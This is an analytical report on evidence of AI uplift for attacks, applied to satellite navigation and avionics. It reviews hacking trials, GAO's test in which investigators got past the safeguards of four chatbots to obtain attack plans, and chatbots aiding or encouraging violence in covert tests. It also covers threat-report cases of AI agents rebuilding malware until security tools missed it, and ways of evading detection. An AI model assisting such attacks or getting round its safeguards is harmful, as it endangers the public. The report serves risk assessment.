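*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to carry out three complete attacks on practice systems and gave half the participants AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI generally did not improve completion rates significantly. On the easiest attack, it raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained people by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

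Novices benefited most at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people either basic skills or the motivation to keep going. The difference matters for estimating risk because motivation also increases the number of people who try at all, and a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure that increase.

The models also refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. This trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial measured models without safeguards. Results without safeguards are more useful to a developer deciding what safeguards a model needs, and results with them are more useful to someone estimating the risk from a chatbot already on sale.

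RAND published those results in May 2026, and newer RAND results superseded them in June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself, using models available in April. It solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each, for under $20 in total. The person supervising it needed no real knowledge of hacking and only had to deal with the occasional stalled process. Participants in the earlier trial had worked for up to eight hours and had almost never solved the harder challenges.

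The new test had no control group, but it hardly needed one because the earlier trial had already shown that people rarely succeeded alone. The new test also changes what researchers should measure, because when a model can do the whole task, a participant's ability to install a program matters much more than their skill at asking questions. The practice systems had no defenders, though, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need people who can detect and respond to attacks.

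Yu and colleagues published a trial in November 2026 that included all three conditions recommended above. The 40 participants had experience testing networks for weaknesses, and each spent eight hours on an identical practice network. Those with AI used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran the same system alone once.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
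|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | No | 13 of 20 |

People with AI scored about two and a half times as high as people alone, but slightly lower than the AI by itself. They did far better than either at getting into the internal network, which is the harder part. The AI was run only once, which is weak evidence of its ability, and it might have got further on another attempt. Even so, anyone judging by the score alone would have concluded that the humans contributed nothing.

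The ratio also depends on whether it compares means or medians. The median score was 13 without AI and 56.5 with it, a ratio of more than 4, while the ratio of the means was about 2.5. A few very good participants raised the mean of the group without AI, and one of them had the highest score in the trial. AI therefore raised typical performance much more than the best performance.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports the same pattern in a public hacking contest. About 73% of teams that used AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of teams without them. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who did. The advantage in solving challenges narrowed among higher-ranked teams, which is consistent with the ratio because strong competitors have a high baseline.

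### What the trials can say about navigation and avionics

The closest published experiment on satellite navigation tested how pilots respond to GPS spoofing, not how much an AI model would help an attacker. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Taylor (2025) put 30 student pilots through three spoofing scenarios in a simulator and observed how quickly they reacted, where they looked and what errors of judgement they made.

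Results from other subjects are still useful if they are compared on the same basis. The table below gives ratios from the trials above and the highest ratio that each control group's performance allowed.

| Trial and measure | Without AI | With AI | *U* | Highest possible *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tests | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 | 20 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 15 |
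| Yu and colleagues, internal network | 15% | 65% | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, paper supplied | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.7 |

None of these reaches a ratio of 5, although most people would consider several of the effects important. In the last two rows, no model could have come close to 5. The same is true of questions about what jamming and spoofing are and what they do to an aircraft, because aviation authorities have explained the subject so thoroughly that a control group with a search engine would get most answers right. A trial on such questions would almost certainly produce a ratio near 1, which would be accurate for those questions but would not show how much a model helps with harder ones.

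The laboratory trial is the closest comparison for any task that involves building or operating equipment. It suggests that good advice on a screen leads to practical success only partly and slowly. It is uncertain how far this applies to radio equipment, which requires different skills from working with living cells. Faults in radio equipment may also be easier or harder for a beginner to describe to a chatbot. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not test the obstacles to obtaining equipment without attracting attention.

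The hacking trials are more relevant to aircraft software and less reassuring. Models from 2026 can cheaply do work that novices could not do a year earlier. But the practice networks were made up of ordinary computer systems, and participants could attack them as often as they liked. Outsiders can rarely make unlimited attempts on an aircraft, as the dispute over the Boeing 787 showed. The trials therefore provide some evidence about aviation systems that outsiders can reach over a network, but none about tampering by hand, because no trial has tested whether AI helps people get access to anything physical.

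Almost all of these experiments measured knowledge and skill, the factor *k* in the earlier model of an attack. They held the other requirements constant by giving every participant the same equipment, the same time and permission to try. That is good experimental practice, but it means one cannot multiply the number of real attacks by a trial's uplift ratio to estimate the effect of AI.

Every trial has a deadline, which also makes the results harder to interpret. A person who would have succeeded in the ninth hour counts as a failure in an eight-hour trial, so if AI mainly makes people faster, saved time can look like a new ability. This distinction matters a great deal for satellite navigation because so much information about it is public. Aguirre and colleagues measured speed directly and found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though the difference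 was not significant. Such comparisons include only the people who finished. If AI enables weaker participants to finish slowly, the average time can get worse even though AI helped everyone. The laboratory trial's estimate of six days avoids this problem because it covers the whole group up to the end of the study. GAO's investigators had no control group, so they could only guess how long their searches would have taken without a chatbot.

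The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and used models that have since been overtaken several times. Its modest estimate may well be too low for the models of December 2026, which can also work on their own for much longer. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting the uplift from newer models. Researchers would collect uplift ratios for many models, work out how they relate to the models' scores on standard tests, and use each new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast looked worrying. The idea is sensible, but it needs many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in almost every respect. It also assumes that test scores follow practical usefulness fairly closely, which the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt.

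Taylor's simulator would also suit an experiment on defence. Researchers would give half of the pilots an AI assistant and measure whether they recognised a false position sooner than the other half. This would show how much a model helps defenders, which none of the trials described here has measured, but not how much it helps attackers.

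## Tests of deployed chatbots and known cases of misuse

In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary users and try the chatbot as the company sells it, with its safeguards on, whereas the safety filters were off in the laboratory trial in biology. Records of real misuse are even more relevant to estimating risk, because the people in them meant to do harm. Both kinds of evidence can show what a chatbot will provide and who asks for it. But they usually lack a comparable group of people without a chatbot, and any figure for uplift then depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

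### GAO's test of four chatbots

Of the official tests, GAO's is the closest to an attack on navigation, because half of it concerned infrastructure. GAO tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used chatbots as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each, so the investigators could not save a scenario for the chatbot they thought most likely to comply. The requests triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, but the investigators circumvented them, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

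GAO asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely verify and checked those through research, interviews and surveillance, but it did not test every step. The people it consulted included a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO called a plan "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions".

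The testers did find mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong places, and in another case high walls would have made the targets difficult to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Both mistakes concern detailed, current knowledge of a particular place, which RAND found to be scarce in 2004. An attacker could correct either one by going to look. A beginner can't spot mistakes in a technical explanation as easily, so equally frequent errors could hinder someone working on radio equipment or avionics more.

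The companies disputed little of what GAO found. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, but did not deny that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. Google said that GAO had used earlier models, and Lichtenberg quotes OpenAI as saying that the testing took place "months ago on an older version of ChatGPT". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

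The point about older models is fair but offers little reassurance. Anyone could still use those models in the spring of 2026, and their successors are more capable and have stronger safeguards. Only repeating the test on the newer models would show whether the added capability or the stronger safeguards matter more.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

The most important claim in GAO's study for estimating uplift is that the chatbots assembled public information in hours instead of weeks or months, but this claim also has the least evidence behind it. GAO timed the chatbots but had no control group of investigators working on the same scenarios with a search engine.

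The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the missing number. Suppose that a plan took 12 working hours with a chatbot, and that a working week has 40 hours:

| Time needed without a chatbot | Working hours | How many times faster with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 16 | 1.3 |
| Two weeks | 80 | 6.7 |
| Three months | 520 | 43 |

"Weeks or months" covers both of the lower rows, which differ by a factor of more than six. The top row is also possible, since an experienced researcher who knows where to look may need only a couple of days. Twelve hours was an upper limit, so the real ratios would be somewhat higher, but this uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about which row applies. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

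GAO's judgement still deserves some weight, because its investigators research unfamiliar subjects for a living and presumably have a good sense of how long that takes. They also had experts to tell them whether a plan made sense, which most attackers would not have. Without that help, they might have spent much longer on bad advice before realizing it was bad. On the other hand, they had no personal stake in the plan and could stop once they had enough for their study, whereas a committed attacker might continue for months and correct mistakes along the way.

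The verification doesn't make up for the missing control group. GAO checked whether the plans would probably work, which measures the quality of the answers, and Amazon's trial showed that a model can give good answers without providing material uplift.

Four tests are also too few to show how often safeguards fail, or which company's fail most. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, said that they were not "a statistically significant sample", according to Lichtenberg. All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if each had only a 47% chance of succeeding (0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). A single success is still enough to show that someone can get round a safeguard. GAO did not publish which chatbot produced which plan, and with one attempt each, a ranking would have been meaningless anyway.

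GAO made no recommendations, but it concluded that misuse of the technology is "a growing risk to national and economic security". One round of testing cannot show growth without an earlier round to compare it with. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the study and is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, said that unless Congress acts, someone will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but her prediction depends mostly on how many people are trying, which the study does not cover.

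The chatbots helped mainly by synthesising public information, and the public record on satellite navigation is at least as large and scattered as the one on the grid. But the plans concerned physical attacks on fixed sites that anyone can visit, and tampering with an aircraft takes access that no plan provides. The drivers and thieves in the incident record who used jamming bought a device that did what they wanted, so they had little to synthesise. The GAO result is most relevant to someone with time and money but no technical background who wants to do something more ambitious than those drivers.

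### Willingness to answer

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN's investigations unit ran a much larger covert test. In November and December 2025 their researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The researchers hinted at violent intent to see whether the chatbots would react. Cueto notes in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that they analysed 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot.

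Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses and often adding the details of a crisis line. Gizmodo considered the findings alarming despite their limited scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses per chatbot, the 76% figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and probably more, because responses to the same scenario resemble one another. Chatbots with similar scores therefore can't be ranked reliably, but the gap between 97% and less than half is much larger than this error.

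The test measures willingness to answer, not uplift, and a chatbot that answers everything can still add very little. One answer that the researchers objected to was a campus map of a high school. Many schools publish such maps, so the answer may have added nothing to what the boy could have found himself. Perplexity had the worst score, but it is built around web search, so its answers may also be the closest to what an ordinary search engine would have provided.

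A campus map is a poor answer to a child who has just hinted at a school shooting, even though it would add little to his ability to carry one out. The chatbot's reply may change what he does next, whether it refuses and offers a crisis line or encourages him. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, according to Security Management. In the risk models described in the first section, such replies affect how many people attempt an attack, not how likely each attempt is to succeed. Similarly, if a chatbot treats jamming as a harmless prank, someone curious about it may go ahead without having learned anything technical.

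Claude had the best record in CCDH's covert test, but in GAO's a few months later it produced an attack plan, as did the other three chatbots. The two tests are only loosely comparable because they used different models and scenarios. However, GAO's investigators kept going after the safeguards had triggered, and a chatbot that usually refuses a casual user may still help a persistent one. Refusal rates from short conversations are therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker can get.

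### Bad answers for people with good reasons to ask

Some people who want to defeat a tracking device are victims of abuse. Abusive partners use GPS trackers, spyware and shared accounts to follow and control people, and the victims increasingly ask chatbots for advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts judged the quality of that advice. They put questions from online forums and earlier research to four chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two services designed for abuse victims, Ruth and Aimee.

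The answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete in 81% of cases, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. For example, when victims worried about spyware on their phones, GPT-4o several times recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but does nothing about a program on the phone. The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced such abuse. Some found the answers overwhelmingly long or hard to follow, and some worried that the advice ignored the risk that an abuser would react violently.

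If a chatbot recommended a jammer to a victim with a tracker on her car and she used one, she would be doing much the same as the driver at Newark and could face a similar penalty. The jammer could also stop her own phone from finding its position, which she might need in an emergency. A useful answer would help her get the tracker found and documented, and refer her to people who know how to do that safely. The harm from a careless answer here falls mainly on the person who asked, so an estimate of what attackers gain would not include it.

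The study also shows that victims and abusers ask about the same devices in the same places, and that the wording of a question is sometimes not enough to tell them apart. Prakash and colleagues sampled 193 questions that involved an intimate partner and asked for technical help. They flagged 54 (28%) as possibly coming from an abuser, such as one asking for spyware that works on a particular phone. They chose the sample to cover many types of abuse, so 28% is not an estimate of how common abusers are among the people who ask.

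The many flawed answers are some evidence that a chatbot would be of little help to an attacker, since wrong advice wastes an attacker's time too. But they may understate how much chatbots can help, because the researchers counted correct but incomplete answers as flawed and tested old models. The general-purpose ones date from August 2024 and February 2025. The researchers also looked at single answers, without follow-up questions, so they did not test troubleshooting over a long conversation.

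### Violent attackers who used chatbots

In a few cases, investigators have examined what attackers asked chatbots. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, investigators found from logs that he had used ChatGPT to seek guidance on explosives and on evading the police. A 16-year-old in Finland used a chatbot for months to work on a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025. Security Management describes both cases. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

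These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not whether the chatbots made a difference. The US Justice Department had the same problem with bomb-making manuals in 1997. Chat logs are somewhat better evidence than owning a manual because they record what the person asked and what he was told, but they don't show what he would have done without the chatbot. The Finnish attacker used a knife and needed no technical knowledge, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have given him a skill he lacked. If the chatbot contributed, it more likely did so by keeping him engaged with the idea for months.

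The Canadian case has led to a lawsuit that is partly about this question. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the family of a badly wounded child sued OpenAI. The family claims that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and also acted as a confidant. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI had banned the attacker before the shooting for violating its usage policies, but did not tell the police because, in its view, the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning". The attacker then opened a second account. A ban may therefore stop a user only for as long as it takes to register again.

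### Missile software in Yemen

The best-known engineering case is more like an attack on navigation, because the users wanted software for a device they would then have to build and test. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found people using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic considered this a new kind of abuse and described three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

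The Yemeni users were in the north, in territory the Houthi movement controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says they were working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and several other missile designs. According to Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI* (2026), they wanted Claude's help with guidance software, and Anthropic has since banned the linked accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that they tested a guided rocket, but the test failed and they did not succeed in "fielding an operational device".

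The failed test does not show whether Claude helped the group a lot, a little or not at all. Rocket tests often fail, even those of experienced engineers, and Claude may have saved the group months of work before the test. It is just as possible that the group would have got as far without Claude, or that bad code caused the failure. Judging how much Claude helped would require knowing how far the group had got before it started using Claude and which problems it had been unable to solve.

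The case illustrates that a model is most likely to help attackers who already have most of what they need. People who can build and launch a rocket have evidently solved many of the problems of materials, workshops and access. A lack of software expertise may have been one of their few remaining obstacles. If so, an answer would help them far more than it would help a novice who asked the same question but had no materials or workshop.

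Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the company's threat report, tested how well models could write flight software for a simulated drone and improve it after each test flight. One task was to keep the drone on course through airspace with jamming and spoofing. Stronger models passed tasks that weaker ones failed, but some of the hardest settings were too difficult for any of them. The researchers concede that a simulation cannot replace tests on real hardware, and they expect materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now. They also write that real actors are already "successfully using models for this kind of work". The weapon in the Yemen case did not work, so that description fits the case only if success means getting useful code.

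The drone task concerned resisting interference, so it does not measure uplift for someone who wants to jam a receiver. Aviation badly needs the civilian counterpart, which is receivers that keep working when someone jams or spoofs them. The effect on drones may still reach airliners indirectly, because much of the spoofing that airliners encounter seems to be aimed at drones. If models make drones harder to mislead, armed forces might give up on spoofing or use stronger interference over larger areas, and nobody can yet say which.

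### What developers' threat reports contain

AI companies monitor their own platforms for misuse and publish some of what they find. The weapons cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It follows three similar reports from 2025. Besides conventional weapons, it covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

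Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift, which it defines as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", close to the definition of marginal uplift in the first section. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. However, its investigators can observe only the operation with AI. One group got from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but the time it would have needed without Claude is an estimate, as it was for GAO.

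One hacking operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, has a partial substitute for a control group because similar groups did the same work before AI. Those groups developed their hacking tools by hand, used them until security companies learned to detect them, and then had to start again. This group's AI agents noticed when a security product detected one of its tools, then changed and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected. This is good evidence that AI made the work faster, but only for people who were already expert. Anthropic says only that attackers can now adapt faster than defenders "at least in theory".

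Anthropic also claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian operation is weak support for this, for the same reason. The company's better examples are a politically motivated hacker and some loosely connected criminals, who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes these campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In RAND's experiments, an AI agent completed attacks that novices had almost never managed alone, which makes the claim considerably more believable than the case studies do by themselves.

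Some of the victims were in transport. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The Russian group's targets included a Southeast Asian government body that deals with shipping and ship tracking. These are serious breaches, but getting into a passenger database does not bring an attacker any closer to the networks on board an aircraft, which have their own barriers and certification.

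The case closest to avionics involved a drone's vision system. The Russian group stole the system's software development kit and spent several days reverse-engineering it, learning how the product was built and who supplied its parts. Ruben Santamarta's work on the Boeing 787 began in much the same way. Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage of its operations but does not list the reverse engineering among those uses, so it is uncertain how much of that work the model did. The group also didn't need to show that it could interfere with a drone in flight to understand the software. Santamarta got stuck at the equivalent step with the 787.

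In a case with a more direct military purpose, Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces. As with most recorded spoofing, the people behind it probably had a government's resources, so a model may be useful to them mainly because it saves labour. Anthropic makes this argument about intelligence work in general in its capability tests, saying that "much of what protects people" is less secrecy than the cost of having analysts sift public data. In one test, the median file contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The model's time is a real measurement, which GAO could not offer, but the human time is based on an assumed reading speed and leaves out the time needed for analysis.

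### What company logs leave out

None of the attackers described above tried to jam or spoof satellite navigation or tamper with an aircraft. That is only weak evidence that nobody has used a chatbot to do so, because several factors affect which cases become public.

A developer can monitor only its own platform. If Anthropic bans someone, it cannot see whether he moves to another company's chatbot. It also cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to use models this way, so company logs probably overrepresent careless users. Anthropic tested open-weight models from China and found that they lagged behind the best models but were still capable enough to be a concern.

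Even on its own platform, a company finds only the misuse that its detection methods pick up. Misuse that looks like ordinary engineering is especially hard to spot, and a competent attacker might split his work into questions that each look innocent. Anthropic reports almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos, its most capable kinds of model, and attributes this to their safeguards, at least for hacking. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also find little misuse if the people misusing these models were better at avoiding detection, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

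Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it has found, so the share of them from one country, such as Yemen, is not a reliable estimate of that country's share of all weapons misuse. A company may also have mixed motives, because publishing shows that it is vigilant and that its models are powerful, but also that people have used its product to design missiles. If a lorry driver bought a jammer after asking a chatbot a few questions, the case would be neither notable nor novel, and might never appear in a threat report even if the company noticed it.

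Counts of suspicious questions would be even less informative. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about GPS jamming, 100 of them intend to jam GPS, and a filter catches 90% of those 100 while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 pilots, students and people who had read about the interference near Schiphol. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be attackers. These numbers are invented, but any realistic filter will have this problem as long as attackers are rare. A question from an attacker also shows only that he wanted to know something. He may have already known most of the answer, failed to understand it or never acted on it.

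Chat logs have one great advantage over the records of jamming and spoofing described earlier, because they can include failed attempts. If someone asked a chatbot about spoofing and then gave up, the company has a record of where he got stuck and what he was told. But the company doesn't know whether a user went on to do anything with what he learned. Aviation authorities see the effects of an attack, but not how the attacker learned to carry it out.

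The most convincing evidence would come from linking cases of people caught with jammers or spoofing devices to their chatbot conversations. The police or a radio regulator could examine these conversations, as investigators did after the explosion in Las Vegas. Finding that someone had discussed the subject would not be enough, since many people will have done that. Investigators would need to find a problem the person had failed to solve with a search engine, a chatbot answer that solved it, and a device that worked only afterwards.

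## Why the reasoning differs from biosecurity

AI developers restricted what their models say about biology without waiting for evidence that strong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, by July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading developer mentioned biological risk. In a later policy proposal, Anthropic singled out biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research, but not interference with satellite navigation. It chose those four dangers because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because AI could plausibly enable it soon. Some of the specific arguments for caution in biology apply to navigation much better than others.

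### The case for caution in biology

Biosecurity used to focus mainly on controlling dangerous materials, such as virus samples. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information is increasingly the greater concern. They ask how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, which applies the idea of marginal uplift to scientific papers. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish because it saves an attacker the most work. That piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique rather than an experimental result.

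How cautious to be depends on the worst case. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a mouse virus they had altered killed even vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might try the same with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think releasing such a virus could threaten civilisation, so they want stronger reasons for publishing than they would for a lesser danger.

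Their other example shows how secrecy can do harm. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin seemed to work against it. At worst, publishing the sequence could have led to a new terrorist weapon, a smaller danger than a global catastrophe. Withholding it kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed.

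Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a severe hazard is worse than overestimating it. Anthropic has acted on the same principle. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an uplift ratio of 2.8 as the threshold for its stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 reached only 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial, but the company applied the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

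Anthropic argues mainly from the size of the possible loss. A pathogen can spread far beyond the people it first infects, and the company cites a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world nearly $8.5 trillion in output in 2020 and 2021. It adds that biological attacks are hard to defend against and may come with little early warning. But it rates its own models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", so the strict rules do not depend on a belief that an attack is likely.

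The same reasoning makes Anthropic less worried about some other weapons. It thinks a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities time to notice. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the main obstacle is getting the materials, and knowledge matters less. Attacks on navigation are more like these cases than like biological attacks. Jamming does its damage in one place at a time, and the need for physical access limits tampering, much as the need for materials limits nuclear weapons.

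### Navigation compared point by point

| | Contagious pathogen | Satellite navigation and avionics |
|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of harm | Can spread by itself and kill millions | Stays within the transmitter's range or on one aircraft or ship, and could kill hundreds |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall it | Signals return when the transmitter stops, but a crash is permanent |
| Main barrier | Laboratory skill, much of it tacit | Little for jamming, more for spoofing, physical access for most tampering |
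| Capable actors | A small minority of scientists, and some states | Many states, and anyone with a bought jammer |
| Detection | Perhaps only once people fall ill | Often during the interference itself, though tracing the source can take months |
| Backup systems | Vaccines and treatments, if they exist | Inertial systems, ground beacons, radar and controllers |
| Legitimate users | Few for the most sensitive details | Few for methods, very many for symptoms and countermeasures |

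Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a dangerous virus, with a plausible range of 23,000 to 405,000. The estimate rises to about 981,000 if future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, though almost none of the people in either group would ever want to engineer such a virus.

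No comparable count exists for navigation. States can clearly interfere with navigation signals. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference Now a Constant of Modern Conflict, SWF Annual Report Finds* (2026) relays the conclusion of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, that interference is now part of the wartime environment. At the other extreme, drivers and thieves use devices they bought.

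Lewis and colleagues explain that the harm from sharing easily discovered information depends on the mix of attackers. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, sharing it does little harm because they already have it. If they are many and unskilled, it can help some of them overcome an obstacle. The states behind most spoofing belong to the first group. The drivers and thieves seem to belong to the second, but they overcame the obstacle by buying equipment. Withholding a general explanation of jamming would therefore mainly hinder the unknown number of people who lack only knowledge.

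Detection is less one-sided than the table suggests. A jammer works only while it transmits, so a radio regulator can search for its signal, whereas a pathogen emits none. But an AI developer has more chances to notice misuse in biology. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, while someone asking about navigation may have a single short conversation.

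The two fields differ most in how many people have good reasons to ask. In February 2026, Anthropic let one large life sciences company exempt up to 10,000 of its staff from the biology filters, and gave exemptions to a few hundred other users. A separate product for people with US security clearances also ran without the filters. (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap in the filters that lasted eleven months.) Many more people than those exempted probably have good reasons to ask, because ordinary medicine overlaps with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom.

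Still, a company can vet ten thousand scientists but hardly everyone who depends on satellite navigation. Roskind (2023) puts the number of receivers in the United States alone at more than 900 million. Most of their owners will never ask about interference, but pilots, controllers, ships' officers and network engineers have to. But very few of these professionals need to know how to produce interference, so at that level of detail navigation is not so different from biology.

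### What losing satellite navigation would cost

The consultancy London Economics estimated in the UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) that Britain would lose about £1.4 billion if satellite navigation stopped working for 24 hours and £7.6 billion if it stopped for seven days. Emergency services, roads and shipping account for 88% of the seven-day loss. Aviation accounts for only £4 million of that, or about 0.05%, because crewed aircraft have so many backups.

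Losing satellite navigation for a week would cost Britain 29 times what the service is worth in a normal week. The economists value its benefits at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week. The two figures have different baselines. The benefit is the difference between today's Britain and one that had never built its services around satellites and used something else. The loss is the difference between a working system and one that suddenly stops, when people have little time to adapt and many of the older skills and tools that would have helped are gone.

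The estimate has several important assumptions:

- The outage is instantaneous and covers the whole country.
- It is the only emergency at the time.
- Existing backups work as planned.
- The economy looks as it did in 2019, before the pandemic.
- The cause can be anything, including a fault in the satellites.

London Economics calls this a reasonable worst case and says more plausible disruptions would be smaller and shorter. It estimated the cost of two such disruptions. A day of jamming at a busy ferry port could cost up to £334 million, but that is the value of all the goods that normally pass through in a day, and most delayed goods would presumably still arrive. Spoofing near a major airport would cost about £1.3 million, mostly by disrupting road traffic and delaying passengers and crews.

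The £7.6 billion figure is therefore better evidence of how much the country depends on satellite signals, and of what backups are worth, than of the damage an attack might do with a chatbot's help. The official scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* begins with a severe technical failure in a satellite constellation and mentions jamming and spoofing only as variations. No individual with a transmitter could block the signals across a whole country for a week. London Economics thinks the right backups could cut the seven-day loss by almost half. The UK government's *Positioning, Navigation and Timing*, from March 2025, lists a ground-based radio navigation system and a national timing centre among its plans, but at that point the government had committed only to developing proposals.

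The estimate also leaves out harms that economists cannot price. Inside GNSS's *PNT Threats, Risks and Disaster* gives the collapse of a government and the coercion of a country as examples. A hostile state might cause an outage long enough to have these consequences, but it would not need an assistant's advice to do so.

### Attempts, uplift and loss

A simple formula puts the two subjects on the same scale:

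added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × loss per success

All the figures in the following example are invented.

| | Navigation | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 60% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 63% | 0.03% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| Added expected harm per year | $3 million | $2 billion |

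The model adds 30 successful attacks a year in navigation and 0.002 in biology, or one every 500 years, but the added harm in biology is more than 600 times as large. The uplift ratios, 1.05 for navigation and 3 for biology, are both below the threshold of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example.

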